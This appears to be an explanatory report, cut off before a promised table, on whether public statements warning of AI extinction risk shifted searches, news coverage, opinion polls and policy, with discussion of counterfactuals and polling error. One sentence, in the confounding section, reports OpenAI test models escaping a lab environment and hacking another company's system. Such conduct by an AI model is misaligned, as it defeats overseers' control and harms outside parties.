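# The measured effects of AI extinction-risk statements on public opinion and policy

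## What were the statements, and what would count as an effect?

Since March 2023, AI researchers, company heads and employees have signed public statements warning that artificial intelligence could escape human control or cause human extinction. The concern is that companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at most mental work, and that nobody yet knows how to control such systems. The four main statements are a March 2023 open letter asking for a pause in training the largest models, a one-sentence warning about extinction two months later, an October 2025 call to prohibit "superintelligence", and a July 2026 letter in which employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to slow down.

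It is unclear what the statements changed. The first two came out within months of the release of the chatbot ChatGPT and its successor model GPT-4, when newspapers, voters and ministers were already paying attention to AI for other reasons. Individuals have also issued warnings, including several in September 2026, but a collective statement has a fixed text, a list of names and a release date, so researchers can at least compare what happened before and after it.

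### The four statements

The earliest is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), or the "pause letter", from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. Fortune (2023) reported over 1,100 signatories on 29 March 2023, and the institute's page showed 31,810 by August 2026.

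The Future of Life Institute's page dates the letter 22 March 2023, but the press coverage dates from a week later. Fortune's report is from 29 March, as is *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, a notice from Mila, the Quebec institute founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who had co-signed. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) partly explains the gap by saying that someone shared the embargoed letter on social media too early. So for up to a week, a few people had seen the letter, but hardly any newspaper readers could have.

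For opinion polls, 29 March is a better dividing line between "before" and "after" than the letter's printed date. People interviewed on 25 March, for example, were polled after the printed date but before the general public had heard of the letter. Counting them in the "after" group would make any effect look smaller.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, published the one-sentence CAIS statement. Its signatories held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists. A CAIS newsletter reported hundreds of signatories, and Digitalrosh's *Statement on AI Risk* reported more than 350. The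 statement contains no request to anyone in particular, so a reader could agree with all of it and still oppose a pause, a treaty and a new regulator.

The Future of Life Institute published the Superintelligence Statement on 22 October 2025, and Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) covered it that day. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The institute's launch release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), defined superintelligence as AI able to outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 initial signatories, while the institute claimed over 15,000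 the same day and 134,015 by August 2026. The press date is again the one to use, because one of the institute's pages gives 22 September 2025 and the launch release now carries 27 March 2026.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the last of the four statements, came out on 28 July 2026. It asked the US government to back an international effort to build technical and governmental tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported more than 1,000 signatories, all from companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's co-founders. The Decoder noted that the signatories wanted the ability to slow development but were not yet asking anyone to do so. It also named two nonprofits that helped organise the letter, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode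 AI. The official page listed 1,171 names on 29 July, and Willison (2026) gave 1,324 on 2 August.

The 350 names on the CAIS statement and the 134,015 on the Superintelligence Statement are not comparable measures of expert agreement. CAIS confirmed its signatories by email or personal contact, while the Superintelligence Statement has an open sign-up page and its total keeps growing.

Only the CAIS statement has the word "extinction" in its main text. In the Superintelligence Statement, the word appears in the preamble, at the end of a list that starts with people losing their economic role. The pause letter includes a question about nonhuman minds that might "replace us", and *Pacing the Frontier* has a sentence about systems developing beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. So someone whom the pause letter fully persuaded might support regulation in a poll but still answer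 no to a question about extinction.

### What the sponsors wanted

In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute said its "central hope" for the pause letter was that the companies racing each other would stop and coordinate on how to proceed more safely. It conceded that the wider reforms in the letter would take longer than six months, but said the letter could help channel the political will for them. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, has also described the more modest aim of making the concern safe to voice.

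The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had a similar aim for its *Statement on AI Risk*. It said that people find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that it kept the text short to overcome this obstacle and open up discussion. CAIS also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take those risks seriously. An opinion is common knowledge in a group when everyone holds it, knows that the others hold it, and knows that the others know this too. A researcher who privately worries about extinction but expects her colleagues to laugh will keep quiet. If half of those colleagues are in the same position, a public list of names can lead all of them to speak up, even though none of them has changed their mind.

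The phrase "common knowledge" also appears in connection with later statements. According to its preamble, the Superintelligence Statement is meant to create common knowledge of the people who oppose a rush to superintelligence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, quotes the preamble in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* to create common knowledge about the possible need for coordination.

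An opinion poll is a poor test of that goal. The sponsors could fairly claim success if talk of extinction went from embarrassing to ordinary among researchers and civil servants, even if public fear of AI did not change. The goal is also rather easy to meet, since collecting and publishing several hundred well-known names largely achieves it.

But the sponsors also asked for harder things. Dan Hendrycks, who directs CAIS, told Vincent in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI should be a global* that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", so public awareness was one aim. In the press release, he wanted governments and industry to put as much effort into AI risk as the world had put into avoiding nuclear war. The Superintelligence Statement also had a party-political target. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* described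 the listing of the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck as an attempt to appeal to Donald Trump's movement.

### Six things that could change

The CAIS statement could affect people's attention, beliefs, priorities or policy preferences, and a change in one does not imply a change in the others. Researchers can measure attention by counting news stories and web searches. But someone who reads about the statement may decide that the executives are exaggerating and not change their beliefs. If they do come to think that AI could end humanity, they may still consider it much less important than their rent or the wait for a hospital appointment. Political scientists use the word "salience" for how important people rank an issue against others. A pollster who asks "are you concerned about AI?" measures concern but learns very little about salience. Support for a policy also needs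 a separate question, because even someone who ranks AI as the most important issue might want a ban, a licensing scheme, or nothing at all from a government they distrust.

The last two effects are on what officials say and what they decide. A minister can easily repeat the warning in a speech. It is harder for her to make a decision, such as signing an order, spending money or calling a summit, and the speech doesn't oblige her to make one.

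In the case of the Superintelligence Statement, broad public support for regulating AI did not carry over into official policy, which was moving in the opposite direction. Hardin reported a national US poll, released alongside the statement, in which 73% of respondents wanted robust regulation of AI and 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Castanet's report of the same launch described a White House staff that had sought to reduce limits on AI development.

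The statement also can't have caused those percentages, because the pollsters had finished before it came out. CAIS's May 2023 press release cited a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatens humanity's future, but that poll was also finished before the statement came out.

A statement can also influence policy without first changing public opinion. Ted Lieu, a member of the US House of Representatives, signed the CAIS statement himself, and *Pacing the Frontier* was a request from industry insiders to a government. Polls alone therefore can't establish or rule out an effect on policy. A later newsletter from the Center for AI Safety relays the argument that broad consensus statements motivate detailed policy work afterwards. That may be right, but the longer an effect takes to appear, the more time other causes have had to act.

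### Telling an effect from a coincidence

In an invented example, 40% of 1,000 adults polled say that AI might cause human extinction. An open letter is then published. A month later, a pollster asks a new sample of 1,000 adults the same question, and 45% say so. This is a before-and-after comparison, which uses the same measure before and after a release but has no group that wasn't exposed to it.

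It is tempting to call the five points the effect of the letter. The effect is really the difference between 45% and whatever the second poll would have shown had nobody published the letter:

effect = 45 − counterfactual

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the statement, and no pollster can observe it. If polls show concern rising from 40% to 45% in the month after a letter, the letter's effect depends on what concern would have been without it. If concern would have stayed at 40%, the letter added five points. If concern was already climbing by three points a month, it would have reached 43% anyway, and the letter added two. If an alarming new chatbot released that month would have pushed concern to 45% anyway, the letter added nothing. The chatbot is then a confounder, which is another cause active at the same time that could produce the change people credit to the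 statement.

Sampling error also makes the size of the rise uncertain. With 1,000 people in each poll, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 4.3 points either way, so the true rise could be anywhere from under one point to more than nine. With 500 people in each poll, the margin is about six points, so there may have been no rise.

The *Pacing the Frontier* letter shows how severe confounding can be. In a report on the letter, Gold noted that OpenAI had disclosed the week before that its test models had escaped a lab environment and hacked into another company's internal system. On the day the letter came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested on a podcast that it might be time to slow AI development. If Americans were more worried in August than in June, a before-and-after comparison could not separate the effects of the hack, the podcast and the letter.

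Before-and-after comparisons are still useful. A sharp break from the trend in a long run of polls, on the day the letter came out, is stronger evidence of an effect than a rise between two isolated polls. These comparisons are even better at showing that an effect was small. If the trend does not change, either the letter did little or something else cancelled out its effect, and the second explanation needs its own evidence.

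A survey experiment deals with the confounder directly. The researcher shows the letter to a randomly chosen half of 2,000 people, then asks all of them the same question. Suppose 45% of those who read the letter say AI might cause extinction, compared with 40% of the others. Both halves have lived through the same month of news, so the gap must come from reading the letter or from sampling error, rather than from the chatbot.

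The researcher, though, has measured the text's effect on people who answer a question a few minutes after seeing it. Most people see only a headline about an open letter, often with a critic quoted underneath, and many have forgotten it by the following week. If one adult in five came across the letter and reacted as the experimental readers did, the national figure would rise by one point, a fifth of the five-point experimental effect, which an ordinary poll could not detect. The experiment can also understate the effect, because some people in the comparison group may have already heard about the letter, which shrinks the measured gap.

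Neither method is much use for studying a single government decision, such as holding a summit, because researchers can't randomise it. They can instead use process tracing, which tests a causal claim about one decision against its dates, documents and participants' accounts. For example, the Future of Life Institute claims in its FAQ that UNESCO, the United Nations' education, science and culture agency, "leveraged" the pause letter to urge member states to move faster on AI ethics. To test this, a researcher would check whether UNESCO's staff had planned the appeal before 29 March, whether their drafts mention the letter, and whether anyone at UNESCO credited it at the time. Dates are most useful for ruling out an effect. If officials had settled on a decision before the letter appeared, the letter did not cause it, but a later decision may or may not be a result of the letter. Participants'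 accounts can fill in some of the gaps, though campaigners tend to claim credit and ministers tend to present ideas as their own. Even a well-documented case will not produce a number comparable to the five points in the poll.

A statement and the policy that follows it sometimes share an earlier cause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports, citing Altman, that OpenAI helped shape the wording of *Pacing the Frontier* and had discussed slowing down with the White House. If the government now pays for the tools that the signatories requested, the dates would fit two explanations equally well: the letter persuaded the government, or talks between OpenAI and the government led to both the letter and the money.

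Mowshowitz drew a related distinction the day after the release. Writing as thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, he said the letter had made him more hopeful both because of its impact and because it was evidence that such a letter could get this much support. The second reason concerns views that most of those employees presumably already held on 27 July, and a good anonymous survey of AI company staff could have revealed those views without a letter.

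## Did news coverage and public searches rise when the statements were released?

Worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the CAIS statement came out. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) plots these searches from August 2021 to September 2025 and attributes the peak to the statement. The peak is the clearest sign that any of the statements drew public attention, but searches rose from what the paper calls "a very low base".

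News coverage is harder to interpret. British newspapers ran about 40% more headlines on AI in April 2023 than in March, after the pause letter reached the press on 29 March. But their AI headlines had already more than tripled between January and February, before the letter came out.

### What people searched for

Trippenbach and colleagues found that the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, which the British government hosted in November 2023, had little effect on searches for "AI extinction". They also list the pause letter among the events after which those searches stayed extremely low. They don't say how much higher searches were at their peak after the CAIS statement than in the weeks before it. By late autumn, search interest in existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) had fallen back towards its earlier level.

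Trippenbach and colleagues also charted searches for "AI suicide" and "AI regulation". Searches for "AI suicide" peaked in April 2023, October 2024 and August 2025, when newspapers reported the deaths of a Belgian man, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III and 16-year-old Adam Raine, respectively. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until the Raine story. The researchers conclude that people respond to harms they can imagine in their own families, and that warnings about extinction haven't made people curious about regulation.

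The chart supports only part of this. The Belgian and Florida deaths also raised searches for "AI suicide", but searches for "AI regulation" stayed flat both times. A vivid, concrete harm wasn't enough to raise them either. The difference in August 2025 may have been the lawsuit that followed Raine's death, or that more people were using chatbots by then.

Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction, and a message test they ran supports this. They describe their Google data as "illustrative but limited".

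### Why "near zero" may not mean zero

These charts use Google Trends, which shows searches for a phrase as a share of all searches in the same place and period, rescaled so that the highest point on the chart is 100. A reading of 100 for "AI extinction" could therefore mean a few thousand searches or a few million.

When a chart compares several phrases, Google sets the highest point of the most popular one to 100 and scales the others relative to it. Suppose "AI suicide" reached 100 in August 2025, and "AI regulation" had tripled from 0.1 to 0.3 in the week of the pause letter. The line for "AI regulation" would still look flat. The data suggests that the Raine story prompted far more searches for regulation than any statement had, but can't rule out a smaller rise in spring 2023.

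The phrase "AI extinction" also favours the CAIS statement, which explicitly mentions extinction. Someone who had just read about the pause letter would more likely search for "AI pause" or "Elon Musk AI letter", and the "AI extinction" line doesn't count those searches. The line probably also misses most people who heard about the CAIS statement. The statement is 22 words long, so anyone who saw it quoted in a news story had already read it and had little reason to search.

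The late May 2023 peak in searches has a plausible event behind it, but some movements in search data have no obvious cause. One summer, searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" jumped on 5 June, stayed high until 1 August and dropped back the next day. Public interest rarely changes that abruptly, so an isolated peak needs a plausible cause before anyone treats it as a change in what people care about.

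Searches also tend to rise and fall with news coverage. In *ChatGPT In News Coverage & Search*, the GDELT Project, which monitors news around the world, compared online news about ChatGPT with searches for it from its launch on 30 November 2022. The two curves were nearly identical. If the same holds for "AI extinction", the CAIS peak in searches may mostly reflect how much journalists wrote that week.

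### British headlines in spring 2023

Roe and Perkins (2023), in 'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT', collected 671 UK headlines from 1 January to 30 May 2023. They searched a newspaper database for headlines containing "ChatGPT", "OpenAI", "AI", "artificial intelligence", "LLM" (large language model) or "Bard", Google's chatbot at the time. The daily rates below are their monthly totals divided by the number of days.

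| Month in 2023 | Headlines | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| January | 38 | 1.2 |
| February | 133 | 4.8 |
| March | 127 | 4.1 |
| April | 178 | 5.9 |
| May, to the 30th | 195 | 6.5 |

The rise from March to April is consistent with the pause letter having had an effect. It may understate that effect, because the first three days of coverage of the letter fall in March. However, the rise was very uneven across newspapers. The Times went from 20 headlines to 33 and the Independent from 28 to 38, while the Guardian went from 19 to 21 and the Telegraph stayed at 31. April also had other AI stories, such as Elon Musk's plan for a rival chatbot called TruthGPT, and monthly totals can't separate their effect from the letter's. Daily counts for the week of 29 March would be much more useful.

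This dataset misses nearly all coverage of the CAIS statement because Roe and Perkins stopped collecting data on the day it came out. May was still the busiest month, partly because of Geoffrey Hinton's resignation from Google and Sam Altman's testimony to the US Senate.

Roe and Perkins also sorted the headlines by theme and put 248 of them (37%) under "impending danger". This category covers more than extinction, since it includes a Daily Mail headline about AI putting a quarter of jobs at risk as well as one about Musk's warning of "annihilation". Roe and Perkins don't break the themes down by month, so readers can't check whether the category's share of headlines grew after the pause letter.

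### How the search term changes the count

Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched the news database Nexis on 8 June 2023 for articles that mentioned AI and contained the phrase "existential risk". She found over 2,000 in English since 2005, including about 200 in UK newspapers. The UK articles covered 16 years, starting in 2007, but Roe and Perkins found more "impending danger" headlines than that in five months.

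Both counts can be right because they measure different things. A journalist can report the CAIS statement accurately without writing "existential risk", since its wording is "risk of extinction". Nerlich notes that her original collection did not include a BBC News summary of the Center for AI Safety's warnings. Her timeline shows interest rising from around 2017, so newspapers had been covering the idea for years before anyone signed these statements.

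A broad search term has the opposite problem. AlgorithmWatch's *How Not to* explains why a project to see how ChatGPT had changed the debate failed. Researchers collected articles from 2013 to 2023 that contained "artificial intelligence" or "algorithm", but the resulting data was messy.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) examines how journalists write about AI. The study used software to label the kind of situation each passage describes, such as a warning or a risky situation, and compared articles from before and after ChatGPT's launch. Warnings took up a much larger share afterwards, and vague references to "AI risks" and "AI dangers", with no explanation of the danger, became more common. This is good evidence that the tone changed, but because the study divides articles at ChatGPT's launch, it can't show whether a letter changed the tone again a few months later.

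Analysts also measure television coverage by searching the words spoken on air. The Columbia Journalism Review used the Internet TV News Archive to do this and found that stations began running nearly daily chatbot stories around early 2023, with business channels ahead of cable news. The GDELT Project reported in *OpenAI Has Faded From Television News* (April 2024) that the company had largely disappeared from television news. These counts provide little more than background, because a company's coverage can fade while the debate about extinction continues, or the reverse.

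### Was the CAIS statement "just another headline"?

CNN's media newsletter complained that news organisations had treated the CAIS statement as "just another headline" on the day of its release, and that some major outlets didn't even have the story on their homepages. It compared this to the early weeks of the Covid pandemic, when newsrooms reported a growing threat without much urgency.

Critics of the warnings describe the same period differently. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* describes the media in 2023 as "flooded with doomsday scenarios". A Fox News media column mocks the Washington Post for joining "the apocalyptic rhetoric race".

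None of these writers measured the coverage, and they could all be right. CNN complained about a lack of prominence and urgency on a single day, while the Freethink essay is about the volume of coverage over several months. An outlet can run dozens of extinction stories in a year and still give the CAIS statement little prominence on 30 May.

Some evidence suggests that readers wanted these stories. According to the Freethink essay, a Guardian journalist reported that a piece on worst-case AI scenarios had five times as many readers as one on best-case scenarios. Ian Hogarth's essay on "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the Financial Times website the day it appeared. Both claims come from the writers of the pieces, and neither piece was a report on a statement, but they make it less likely that editors ignored extinction for lack of reader interest.

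Editors also ran stories about AI extinction without a statement to prompt them. On 26 January 2023, two months before the pause letter, the Daily Star ran a headline about superhuman AI robots driving humans extinct. Time put "The End of Humanity" on the cover of its 12 June issue. The accompanying essays were online by 31 May, one day after the CAIS statement, so the magazine had almost certainly planned the issue before the release.

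### Attention in 2026

The search data from Trippenbach and colleagues ends a month before the Superintelligence Statement, and well before *Pacing the Frontier*. The relevant attention figures for 2026 are about individual resignations. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compared X posts by three people leaving AI companies. Jan Leike's post about leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post about leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in 48 hours, and Jacob Coxon's post about leaving Anthropic in September 2026 passed 100 million within days.

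Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, which had at least 16 times as many views. If he is right, the wording of a warning explains very little of the attention it gets. He suggests that public anger about data centres had made people more receptive, and that posts which happen to spread early tend to keep spreading. But he wrongly describes the 100 million views as "over 100 million accounts". X counts a view each time the post appears on a screen, so one person scrolling past it five times can add five views.

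### Did extinction crowd out present harms?

Within weeks of the CAIS statement, critics argued that talk of extinction was distracting people from harms AI was already causing, such as biased algorithms and lost jobs. In the magazine Noema in July 2023, Blake Richards and three co-authors gave the clearest explanation of how this could happen. They wrote that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from each other about where to direct it.

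Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) make a similar complaint in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, though they worry mainly that fear will lead to excessive regulation. They claim that existential risk "gets most of the attention, while other risks are downplayed".

Existential or long-term risks were the focus of a minority of the coverage in two studies of AI news. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted news coverage of AI risks from six regions into categories. Existential threats had their highest share in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0%. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) classified Swedish articles by the kind of risk they discussed. From January 2023, articles on short-term risks increased the most, while those on long-term risks rose more modestly. Most articles made no central argument about risk.

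A small share doesn't settle the matter, however, because the share can fall while the total rises. Suppose a newspaper prints 100 articles on AI in February, five of them about extinction, and 400 in June, 12 of them about extinction. Its extinction coverage has more than doubled, but the share of its AI articles that are about extinction has fallen from 5% to 3%. A campaigner against biased algorithms could complain about the seven additional articles or take comfort from the falling share, but she needs to know how many articles on bias the newspaper would have printed without the extinction stories.

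Searches did not shift away from AI's present harms in 2023. After that spring, searches for "algorithmic bias" were 0.5 standard deviations (a measure of how much a series normally varies) higher than in the months between ChatGPT's launch and the spring. Searches for "AI ethics" were up by 1.0 and "copyright" by 1.3, though "lethal autonomous weapons" was down by 0.5. But interest in AI as a whole was growing, so searches for these topics might have been even higher without the warnings.

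A simple statistical model of Google searches since January 2022 is meant to correct for this by holding general interest in AI constant. It covers four harms, five critics who focus on present harms and five organisations. For ten of these 14 topics, interest in existential risk had no effect distinguishable from zero. For the other four, a rise of one standard deviation in interest in existential risk was associated with increases of 0.4 for the linguist Emily Bender and 0.3 for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, and decreases of 0.3 for copyright and 0.1 for AI ethics.

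The effects are small, and the model is fragile. It assumes that only general interest in AI drives both kinds of search, which is hard to believe for 2023. It also implies that interest in existential risk slightly reduced searches for Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on that risk. If the model can produce an odd result of that size, the decrease in AI ethics searches may well be noise too.

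Several critics also gained Twitter followers faster during and after the spring, including Bender and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal. This seems to count against crowding out, but it could also have happened because journalists who cover an extinction warning often call a critic for the other side. That coverage can make the critic better known even though readers may learn nothing about biased algorithms.

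Funding did not fall either. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. It had given $0.57 million over five years in 2021. But foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so the 2023 decision may have been well under way before the CAIS statement.

The best evidence that existential risk crowded out attention to present harms comes from the Bletchley summit, where three of the four roundtables on risks covered topics related to existential risk. The organisers said that other international and national processes were better suited to addressing present harms. But the American executive order on AI, issued a few days before the summit, also covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses.

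All of these indicators stop in late 2023. Because they are totals, they don't show whether an editor commissioned a piece on extinction instead of one on faulty facial recognition. Experiments can test whether reading about extinction makes a person care less about present harms, but they can't show which articles editors would otherwise have commissioned.

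## Did public fear of extinction from AI rise after the 2023 statements?

Americans were no more concerned about extinction from AI in November 2023 than in April 2023, and by the end of 2024 they were less concerned. In Britain, the share of people who named AI as a likely cause of extinction more than doubled between February 2022 and June 2023, but ChatGPT was also released in that period, so the statements may not explain the rise. The two polls that best bracket the CAIS statement, taken six weeks before it and three days after, suggest at most a small rise in everyday worry about AI.

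### The American series

The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". The series starts with *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), a one-day poll of more than 20,000 people.

| Date | Sample | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 19% | 46% |
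| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 18% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 18% | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | – | 36% |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 adult citizens | 14% | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 16% | 43% |

The first poll in the series took place five days after newspapers reported the pause letter. With no reading from before any of the statements, the series can't show whether the letter frightened anyone. In an early American poll listed in AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), 44% were worried about AI as an existential threat and 55% were not. That is close to 46%, but the question was different, so it isn't a proper baseline.

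Another problem with the first poll is that respondents read a question about a six-month pause just before the one about extinction. The pause question quoted the letter's phrase "profound risks to society and humanity", so some respondents may have reported concern because they had just read that experts were concerned.

YouGov tested this a few days later with a new sample. It moved the pause question after the extinction question, added eight other possible causes of extinction, and let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity (10% did). The total was again 46%. Question order probably made little difference, though YouGov changed several things at once and their effects could have cancelled out.

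Respondents to the same poll reported concern readily. A quarter were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity, and one in ten were concerned about all nine causes. AI came fifth, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), pandemics (53%) and climate change (52%). YouGov also asked about extinction in general, before naming any cause, and only 43% were concerned, compared with 46% for AI. Anyone who fears extinction from AI should also fear extinction in general, so naming a cause seems to make people more likely to report concern.

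So 46% is a poor estimate of how many Americans were actually afraid. It is still useful for comparisons over time, because YouGov used the same wording in April and November, and a question that exaggerates fear in one month should exaggerate it by a similar amount in the other. YouGov's articles on the 2025 polls paraphrase the question, but they treat the results from December 2024 onwards as one series. Nanji's *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, a summary of YouGov's results, is the source of the December figure. The switch between adults and adult citizens should matter little, since most American adults are citizens.

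### How much did concern change in 2023?

Concern fell by three points between 3 April and 20 November, from 46% to 43%. If both polls were simple random samples, the 95% margin of error on the change would be:

1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 / 20,810 + 0.43 × 0.57 / 1,989) ≈ 0.023

The estimated fall of 3 percentage points has a margin of error of 2.3 points, so the true change would be somewhere between a fall of 5.3 points and a fall of 0.7. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the November poll, which was a tenth of the size of the April one.

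YouGov surveys volunteers from an online panel, not a simple random sample, and weights their answers so that underrepresented groups count for more. If only a handful of young men without degrees respond, each gets a large weight, and the result depends heavily on what those few people think.

Weighting raised the margin of error in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an August 2025 poll of 1,128 Americans, from 2.9 points to the 3.8 that YouGov reports. The largest weight was nearly 100 times the smallest, and the weights had a standard deviation of 0.851 around an average of one. A standard approximation multiplies the unweighted margin by the square root of one plus the square of that standard deviation, which is about 1.31 here.

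If the weights in the two 2023 polls were about as uneven, the margin on the change grows from 2.3 points to 3.0, which puts the true change between a fall of about six points and no change. Rounding adds a little more uncertainty, because YouGov publishes whole percentages. American concern about extinction from AI therefore fell slightly or stayed about the same over those months, and a rise of several points is very unlikely.

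This is a limit on the net change, and the effect of the CAIS statement could be quite different. For example, if concern would otherwise have fallen to 38% as people got used to chatbots, the statement added five points even though the polls show a fall. Concern could also have jumped in June and faded by November, since YouGov has no reading in between. But the polls count against the simpler claim that the CAIS statement left Americans more afraid of AI than they had been that April.

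The biggest changes in the series came in periods when none of the four statements came out. Concern fell by seven points between November 2023 and December 2024, with a margin of error of about 4.7 points after the same allowance for weighting. It then rose by six points between March and June 2025, with a margin of about 5.3. If concern can move this much without a statement, an effect of two or three points would be very hard to detect.

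The rise in spring 2025 doesn't look specific to extinction either. If a warning about extinction had caused it, fear of extinction should have grown faster than fear of deepfakes (realistic fake video and audio). YouGov (2025) reported that the share of Americans "very concerned" about deepfakes rose from 58% to 63% over the same three months, and the share very concerned about human dependency on technology rose from 45% to 50%. The share very concerned about extinction rose only two points, from 14% in March to 16%. YouGov's March poll had found little change in that concern since December. Americans were becoming more negative about AI in general, and the share expecting it to harm society had been rising since December.

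### The British series

Since 2016, YouGov has shown people in Britain a list of possible causes of human extinction and asked them to choose up to three that they think are most likely. YouGov (2023) reported that 5% chose "robots/artificial intelligence" in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% in June 2023.

The last rise, from 7% to 17%, is too large for sampling error to explain. Even if each poll had only 1,000 people, the margin of error on the change would be about three points before accounting for weighting. The rise also breaks clearly from the earlier trend, since the figure had gained only two points in the previous six years. AI was the only cause on the list that more people chose than in 2022.

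YouGov's article mentions both ChatGPT and the CAIS statement as background to the rise, but the poll can't separate their effects. The launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the pause letter and the CAIS statement all fell within the 16 months between the two readings. If YouGov had also asked in early March 2023, before the letter and the statement, a result of 8% would have suggested that the rise came after them, and 16% that it came before.

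Britons also didn't become more worried about extinction overall. About one in ten expected an extinction event in their lifetime, the same as the year before. More people named AI as a possible cause, but it was still well behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%).

A related question showed a larger rise. The share of Britons who wanted the government to have realistic contingency plans for threats from robots and AI was 27% in 2016, 44% in 2022 and 64% in June 2023. Because support had already grown by 17 points before ChatGPT or any of the statements, some of the later 20-point rise might have happened anyway, though it was much faster than the earlier growth.

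AI was still a minority answer in a later British survey, in which about 9% of respondents mentioned it when asked to name three likely causes of extinction within 100 years without seeing a list. People choose an answer from a list more readily than they think of it themselves, so the lower figure doesn't show that concern had halved since June 2023.

### Why the two series can disagree

The British figure rose by ten points and the American one fell by three, but both could be accurate, mainly because their baselines differ. The British comparison starts nine months before ChatGPT's release, and the American one starts four months after it and several days after the pause letter. If fear of AI rose in both countries over the winter of 2022–23 and then levelled off, YouGov would have found a large rise in Britain and no rise in the United States.

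The questions also differ: the British poll measures how AI ranks against other threats, while the American poll measures how concerned people are about it. Someone who was somewhat concerned about AI in 2022, but ranked it behind war, climate change and pandemics, would not have chosen it in the British poll. If a month of headlines moved AI into her top three while she remained only somewhat concerned, she would add to the British rise but give the American poll the same answer as before.

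Differences between countries probably matter less than the choice of question. In August 2025 YouGov asked Americans the British question, and 16% chose robots or AI, almost the same as the 17% of Britons two years earlier. In both polls, 55% chose nuclear war. But when asked a different question in June 2025, 43% of Americans said they were concerned about AI ending the human race, 27 points more than chose robots or AI in August.

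Poll questions varied even more in 2023. In April, the think tank Rethink Priorities (2023) asked Americans to choose the single most likely cause of extinction, and separately asked how likely AI was to cause it within 10 and 50 years. In August, YouGov asked registered voters whether AI could "someday pose a threat" to the existence of the human race, according to a summary by the radio station WIOD (*Poll*, 2023).

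| What Americans said in 2023 | Share |
|---|---|
| AI is the single most likely cause of extinction (Rethink Priorities, April) | 4% |
| Extinction from AI is at least moderately likely within 10 years (Rethink Priorities, April) | 9% |
| The same, within 50 years (Rethink Priorities, April) | 22% |
| AI is at least somewhat likely to end humanity, with no time limit (YouGov, April) | 44% |
| At least somewhat concerned that AI will end humanity (YouGov, April) | 46% |
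| AI could someday pose a threat to human existence (YouGov, August) | 75% of Democrats, 78% of Republicans |

Only asking the same question repeatedly can show whether public fear of AI changed. The April figure of 4% and the August figure of over 75% come from different questions, so they don't show that fear rose sharply after the CAIS statement. Comparing two other rows in the same way could suggest that it fell.

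### Six weeks before and three days after

Rethink Priorities' two polls come closest to a proper before-and-after comparison for the CAIS statement. In April 2023, it surveyed 2,523 Americans and analysed responses from 2,444 of them. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) consistently dates this poll to 14 April, though one version of the report also gives 21 April. Rethink Priorities (2023) surveyed another 2,503 people on 2 and 3 June and analysed responses from 2,407. Both times it recruited people from the same online platform and used a statistical model to adjust the results to the adult population.

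The June respondents answered within days of the news coverage, which should make any effect of the statement easier to detect. The two reports share only one question in the same form, which is how much people worry in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI. The second and fourth rows below are calculated from the published shares.

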